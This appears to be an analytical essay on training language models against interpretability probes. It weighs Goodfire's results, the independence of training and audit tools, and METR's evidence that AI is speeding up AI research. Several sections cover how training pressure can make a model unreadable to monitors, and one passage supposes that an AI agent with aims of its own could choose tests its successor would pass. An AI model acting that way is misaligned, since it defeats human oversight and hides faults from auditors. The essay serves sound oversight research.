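Another post, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, used the phrase "the most forbidden technique", safety researchers' existing term for training on the signals people use to see what a model is thinking. The post acknowledged that choosing among the parts of a gradient is different from penalising a bad thought, but left open whether the difference helps. A commenter thought it would help only if developers understood every part, because otherwise the training pressure would move to the parts they didn't understand.

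McGrath replied in the first thread that he would endorse the technique for a frontier training run only if somebody found a strong solution to the problem of independent testing. He also repeated a commitment that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic asked how that fitted with selling to the leading AI companies, which say they are pursuing it. McGrath thought they were unlikely to be major customers because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and each would have a strong incentive to copy the method and cut Goodfire out. But he declined to rule them out, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how a good technique would reach the models that matter.

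The critic welcomed these answers but remained doubtful, because a frontier company could buy Goodfire and it was hard to see where else investors expected profits to come from besides frontier training. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought that training on interpretability was only one of several directions for the company and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. Even if McGrath has no plan to sell the method to frontier companies, the commercial incentive to do so may still exist.

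Nanda also defended the research itself in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers already train on imperfect measures of a model's behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason not to train on its internals too. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using internals. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as a test set, since he didn't trust any existing lie detector. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a common kind of reward model is essentially a probe on a network's last layer, so developers had long been doing something similar without obvious damage to interpretability.

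A critic answered that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still look for trouble in the written reasoning or the activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nowhere else to look. The critic also expected companies to use a method they found useful until somebody proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that showing such harm would be fairly easy and should be a priority. He and the critic largely agreed that the question is empirical but disagreed about who should bear the risk until it is answered.

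Nanda's prediction about when the method would work fits the November results. He argued that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution, so evading a penalty needs to be harder than learning the desired behaviour. The desired behaviour was easy to learn in Goodfire's experiments. The arithmetic model could learn that the target was always the lowest number, Gemma could always retract a claim, and the models asked for harmful answers could refuse. The same penalty might have a different effect if honest success were very difficult, as it may be on the hardest research tasks.

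Nanda was more worried about developers who keep refitting the probe during training, because this puts more pressure on the model to become unreadable. Fel and colleagues found some support for this in a very small artificial network. When they updated the constraint often, a simple probe could no longer read the concept, but a more flexible one still could.

### Separate tools for training and testing

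To address the testing problem, McGrath suggests in the Goodfire essay that developers train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. Training tools must take little compute because they run on every example, so he suggests sparse autoencoders and methods that break up a network's weights. Tests on a finished model can take longer, so they could use activation oracles or interpretability agents that investigate at length. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical.

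A separate reason to use different tools for training and oversight is that the best tool for changing a model may not be the best one for measuring it. Fel and colleagues trained a network to tell land birds from water birds using photographs in which the background always matched the bird, so the network could succeed by looking at the background. Discouraging this with a direction found from average activations gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group of photographs, compared with about 80% using a probe trained to detect the background.

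Separate tools help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two tools misses a fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two tools each miss 10% of faults (*p* = 10%) and their misses are independent, 1% of faults would get past both. That share would rise to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) were 0.5. If the tools always missed the same faults, the second would add nothing.

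The November experiments give some evidence about ρ. When the gradient passed through a harmfulness probe in one layer, the original probes in many other layers also lost accuracy, so moving an old probe elsewhere in the network didn't help. Newly fitted probes worked in all the layers tested. A more flexible probe added only 0.02 to 0.04. The failures spread across closely related tools but not to newly fitted ones. Nanda expects some independence between broader families of tools as well, and argues that "interpretability is not a single technique that breaks or not". He says he doesn't know whether training on a probe would damage an activation oracle.

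McGrath acknowledges that the tools can differ only so much, since the most successful ones so far all assume that a network represents concepts as a sparse combination of directions. If training moved a concept into a form that doesn't fit this assumption, they might all miss it. He is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can learn to read many kinds of representation. But an oracle is itself a trained network, and researchers would have to recheck its accuracy on each new model, which again requires cases with known answers.

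### If an AI system chose both sets

In one of the November experiments, an AI system already chose what to train against. The network being trained had to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, but doctors often treat the condition with a tube, so a network can score well by detecting the tube. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 features from a sparse autoencoder and rated how far each represented a misleading cue, without labels showing which patients had tubes. Fel and colleagues then trained the network to rely less on the features Claude had picked. On the hardest group of patients, ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Training with Claude's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. The evidence that it exceeded that result is weak, because each test group had only 25 patients and a single patient changed a group's accuracy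 by four percentage points.

The agent usefully found other misleading cues too, such as heart monitor leads and text at the edge of the image. But if it had overlooked a cue when choosing the training features, it would probably have overlooked it again when choosing the tests. In the formula above, ρ would be close to 1 for that cue, even if the two sets of tools looked very different. An agent based on the model under test, or on a close relative, would share more of that model's blind spots. An agent with aims of its own could also favour tests that its successor would pass, and a person who reviewed only the results would see no problem.

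Speed is a problem even if the agent is honest, because Amodei's safeguard depends on running the interpretability test only rarely. The agents that Ning and colleagues used to improve training recipes ran 1,197 trials. If each trial had ended with a pass-or-fail audit and the agents had kept whatever passed, the audits could have supplied training with up to 1,197 bits of information and would no longer have been independent of it. This would have happened through ordinary trial and error, without anyone deciding to train on the test tools.

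The test tools could stay separate from training if the agent that trains a model never chose them or learned their detailed results. A different group would have to choose the tools, limit how often the audits ran, and sometimes plant a fault to check that the tools still worked. Anthropic's red-team exercise shows that people can do this for one model. But it takes skilled people's time, and a company whose AI systems produced new models every few weeks would be tempted to automate this work too.

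### From small models to frontier ones

The two Goodfire papers show that, in models with 7 to 12 billion weights, a probe can serve as a reward and remain useful as a monitor, at least over short runs, if the gradient doesn't pass through the probe. Fel and colleagues also trained the largest model in either paper, with 32 billion weights, against backing down when a user wrongly challenged its answer. Its performance on general benchmarks didn't suffer, but the probe retests they report are for the version with 7 billion weights. On that model, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and a new probe scored perfectly.

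*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's TIME report on the November paper, puts the tested models at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel's paper calls the question of frontier scale open. He told TIME that he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which is plausible and would make the signals easier to use. But larger models also tend to be trained for much longer, on harder tasks. Fel and colleagues found that longer training could degrade a probe even when a frozen model supplied the scores, so a result after a few hundred updates is weak evidence about a run many times as long.

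Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who commented on a draft of the paper, told TIME that the technique "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical value would depend partly on whether the gains justified the human effort of finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns. McGrath thinks it could be one of the biggest advances in alignment if it scales and researchers overcome the loss of monitoring. Developers could test whether monitoring still works by planting a fault in a large model, training the model with one set of tools for the length of a real training run, and asking a separate team to find the fault with tools not used in training. Neither Goodfire paper includes such a test.

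## Whether capability research or oversight would speed up more

Even if developers could train a model with one set of interpretability tools and test it reliably with another, oversight might still fall behind. If automation tripled the rate of new models but only doubled the speed of audits, people would understand less and less of what companies built, however good the tools were. The four positions therefore also disagree about these rates. There are now published estimates of how much faster capability research is going, but far less evidence about audits.

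### A formula and two hypothetical cases

The formula for the gain from turning part of a network into code also applies to research, where a share *s* of the work becomes *m* times as fast:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that automated interpretability speeds up. In capability research, that might include finding out why a training run failed or which examples taught a bad habit. In an audit, it might include searching a model's activations for signs of a hidden fault. Every number in this table is hypothetical, and *m* is 10 throughout:

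| Case | Share of capability research | Speed-up | Share of audit work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight gains more | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| Oversight falls behind | 0.3 | 1.37 | 0.1 | 1.10 |

In the top row, an audit used to take 100 hours, half of them spent on experiments. Agents cut the experiments from 50 hours to 5, but experts still spend 50 hours deciding what the results mean, so the audit takes 55 hours. Someone who thinks that looking inside models has done little for capabilities would expect something like this row. The bottom row fits the view of someone who shares McGrath's expectations for interpretability in training but thinks experts must recheck nearly everything an AI inspector reports.

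The parts of an audit that stay slow limit how much faster the whole audit can get. If people still do half of the work, making agents 100 times as fast as people instead of 10 times would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.82 to 1.98, and no agent could bring it to 2.

Automating a small share of capability research can speed it up more when other parts are already automated. Suppose agents already do 60 of every 100 hours of the work ten times as fast, without using interpretability, so the total falls to 46 hours. If automated interpretability then does another 10 of the original hours ten times as fast, the total falls to 37. That is a 24% speedup, compared with 10% if nothing else had been automated. So although interpretability has contributed only modestly to capability research so far, its effect may not stay modest.

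### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one round of work, but a better model can raise both *s* and *m* for the next round. Suppose the share of capability research that automated interpretability speeds up starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.2 with each generation of models, while the share of audit work stays at 0.5. Research then speeds up by factors of 1.10, 1.37, 1.82 and 2.70 over four generations, matching the audit speedup in the third and exceeding it in the fourth.

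Better models would speed up audits too, though with a delay. A company can use a new model for research at once, but it would be unwise to rely on it for audits before anyone has audited it. If the company used the previous model for audits, and that model worked only five times as fast as people, audits in the top row would speed up by a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.82. The delay makes little difference as long as the experts' half of the work is the main constraint.

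A shortage of computing power would probably slow capability research more than oversight work such as audits. Agents can think of changes to a training recipe much faster than a company can test them on a large model. Most experiments on a finished model only require running it and analysing or altering its activations, which takes far less computing power than training it.

Capability research has an advantage because a better training recipe helps every later model, while each new model needs its own audit. Some auditing tools can be reused on closely related models, which represent things in similar ways, but an audit's conclusions can't. If research produces models 1.10 times as often and each model takes 1.5 times as much work to audit, audits have to go 1.65 times as fast to keep up. The 1.82 in the top row would be just enough, but it would fall short if each model took twice as much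 work, since audits would then have to go 2.2 times as fast.

### Work with a score to climb

How much of an audit AI systems can take over depends on how easily somebody can check their work. Carlsmith ranks research by this in his essay on automating alignment research. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" tasks, in which a score shows whether a change helped. Much capability research is like this, including the search loops that keep whatever lowers the loss. Empirical alignment research is harder to evaluate, but it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

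Developers with a reliable score can train a model on it directly, or keep adjusting the model's prompts and tools until the results improve. If the check is poor, the model may learn to cheat it, or people may be unable to judge the output. Carlsmith distinguishes checks on the work itself from checks on the process that produced it. A manager who can't follow a colleague's proof may still know that the colleague is honest and careful, but people usually have less evidence of that kind about an AI system.

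Interpretability includes all three kinds of research. Labelling a neuron or finding a planted fault can be scored, and working out how a circuit performs a task is ordinary science. Deciding whether a pattern in the activations amounts to a hidden goal is partly conceptual, because someone has to define what counts as a hidden goal. Agents could therefore take over most of the labelling and experiments in an audit long before they could judge whether a model has a hidden goal.

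Carlsmith takes some comfort in capability research having similar problems. Companies also need to know whether an automated researcher's results are sound, and they have commercial reasons to learn how to check them. But he worries that the solutions might come too late to help with alignment, and that mistakes there could be more serious. He would have AI systems do much of the checkable research first, including research on how to check the rest. For example, agents could plant thousands of faults of many kinds and measure which auditing methods find them. This would increase the share of audit work that people could safely hand over.

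He also lists practical obstacles. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and AI systems do best at tasks developers have worked hard to teach them. The share of audit work that AI can speed up therefore depends partly on how much money, staff time and computing power companies devote to it.

### One figure for two shares

Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D is the nearest published figure to *s*, but it doesn't separate capability work from safety work. If a fifth of the work is on safety, which is a guess for the arithmetic, Claude could lead 30% of capability work and 10% of safety work (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%), or 20% of capability work and 50% of safety work (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%). If the work Claude led went ten times as fast, capability research would speed up more in the first case (1.37 times, against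 1.10 for safety), and safety research would speed up more in the second (1.82 times, against 1.22 for capability).

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation covers research as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the same would happen with audits. Work that Claude leads also won't necessarily go ten times as fast, since people may still have to review it.

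### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of capability research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

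The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier figure in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the comparison. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. As a hypothetical example, if the index rose 10 points a year in that period and 20 points a year afterwards, the rate of progress doubled, but if the normal rate was 14 points, it rose by a factor of only 1.4. The index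 also covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap. That reasoning would also apply to interpretability if it were one of the causes.

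The other evidence is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

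Company reports may also understate acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August did so overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

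### What audits would need to match

If audits were just keeping up before, audit work grows in step with capabilities, and *m* is 10, AI would have to speed up roughly 56% of audit work to match METR's figure of a doubling. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 the share would be 26%, and at 3 it would be 74%. Agents might manage 26% by running experiments and labelling features, but 74% would probably require handing some of the verdicts over to them.

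Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of research labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
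2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement keeps growing. She estimates that it is now about 10.

This is close to the staff's figure of 12, but agreement between a rough model and a weak poll is only weak evidence for either. If she is right, the formula implies that at most a tenth of researchers' former work still takes as long as it did. Audits in which experts still did half the work would speed up far less.

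Her second step also suggests an advantage for oversight. With the square root, ten times the labour increases research output only about 3.2 times. If audits depended much less on compute, and their output grew with labour to the power of 0.9, the same increase in labour would raise audit output about 7.9 times. The 0.9 exponent and the assumption that AI could supply every kind of audit labour are both hypothetical.

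### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A single speed-up matters less than whether each one leads to another of the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, builds simple models of this. In a note discussing it on METR's website, two of the economists avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people disagree about what it means. They ask whether the feedback from better AI models to further improvements is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", and break this feedback into separate effects. The most uncertain effect is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI models improve.

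The two economists list several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data, training compute or compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe the paper's numerical estimates as very loose. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it also warned, in a passage thezvi quotes, that its understanding changed several times during the assessment.

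Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If, to use invented figures, a 1% gain in capability adds 2% to labour, each 1% of labour adds 0.5% to effort, and each 1% of effort adds 0.8% to capability, the product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. This corresponds to Yudkowsky's *k*, and because it is below 1, the gains die out.

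METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the link from models to labour, but only slightly more confident in the link from labour to effort. He argues that a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the strictest views on bottlenecks, but that compute could still become one later.

Interpretability could strengthen the last link by helping researchers learn more from each experiment. In the invented example, raising that link from 0.8 to 1.0 would bring the product to exactly 1, and the gains would no longer die out. Even a modest contribution could make that difference if the product were already close to 1. If the product were 0.4 or 1.5, the same contribution would only change how quickly the gains shrink or grow. Nobody has estimated the product well enough to know which case applies.

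### What developers could disclose

Sarma and colleagues found gaps in reporting on computing power and AI-generated ideas, and no systematic reporting of how much AI R&D companies have automated. Figures on all three would greatly improve estimates of the research speed-up. They would not separate the contribution of interpretability from that of coding or data work, although a record of where ideas came from might do so if companies noted which ones began with examining a model's internals.

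The economists' paper includes a wish list of facts that companies could release about AI's effect on AI R&D. Facts about the overall effect would have the same limitation. In October, UK AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need, and it plans to develop them with industry. Common practices could make audits at different companies easier to compare, but companies can follow a practice without publishing anything about it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon release an analysis of its speed of progress.

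To show how it uses interpretability, a developer would have to report how much AI labour and computing power it uses to study models in order to improve them, and how much to check them. One probe can serve both purposes, but the developer could record whether each finding led to a change in training. It would probably regard those records as part of the roadmap McCandlish wants to protect. An outside evaluator working inside the company could see them and publish only the ratio between the two uses. Thezvi, following a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report, which would also let outsiders examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

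A company could publish how many days it spent auditing each model, how many hours experts spent on the audit, and how long it waited before using the model for its own research, while revealing very little about how to train a better model. If audits got shorter and took fewer expert hours as the number of models rose, outsiders could ask whether agents had made the audits faster or the company had made them less thorough. The company could help answer that by planting faults for the auditors to find and publishing how many they missed.
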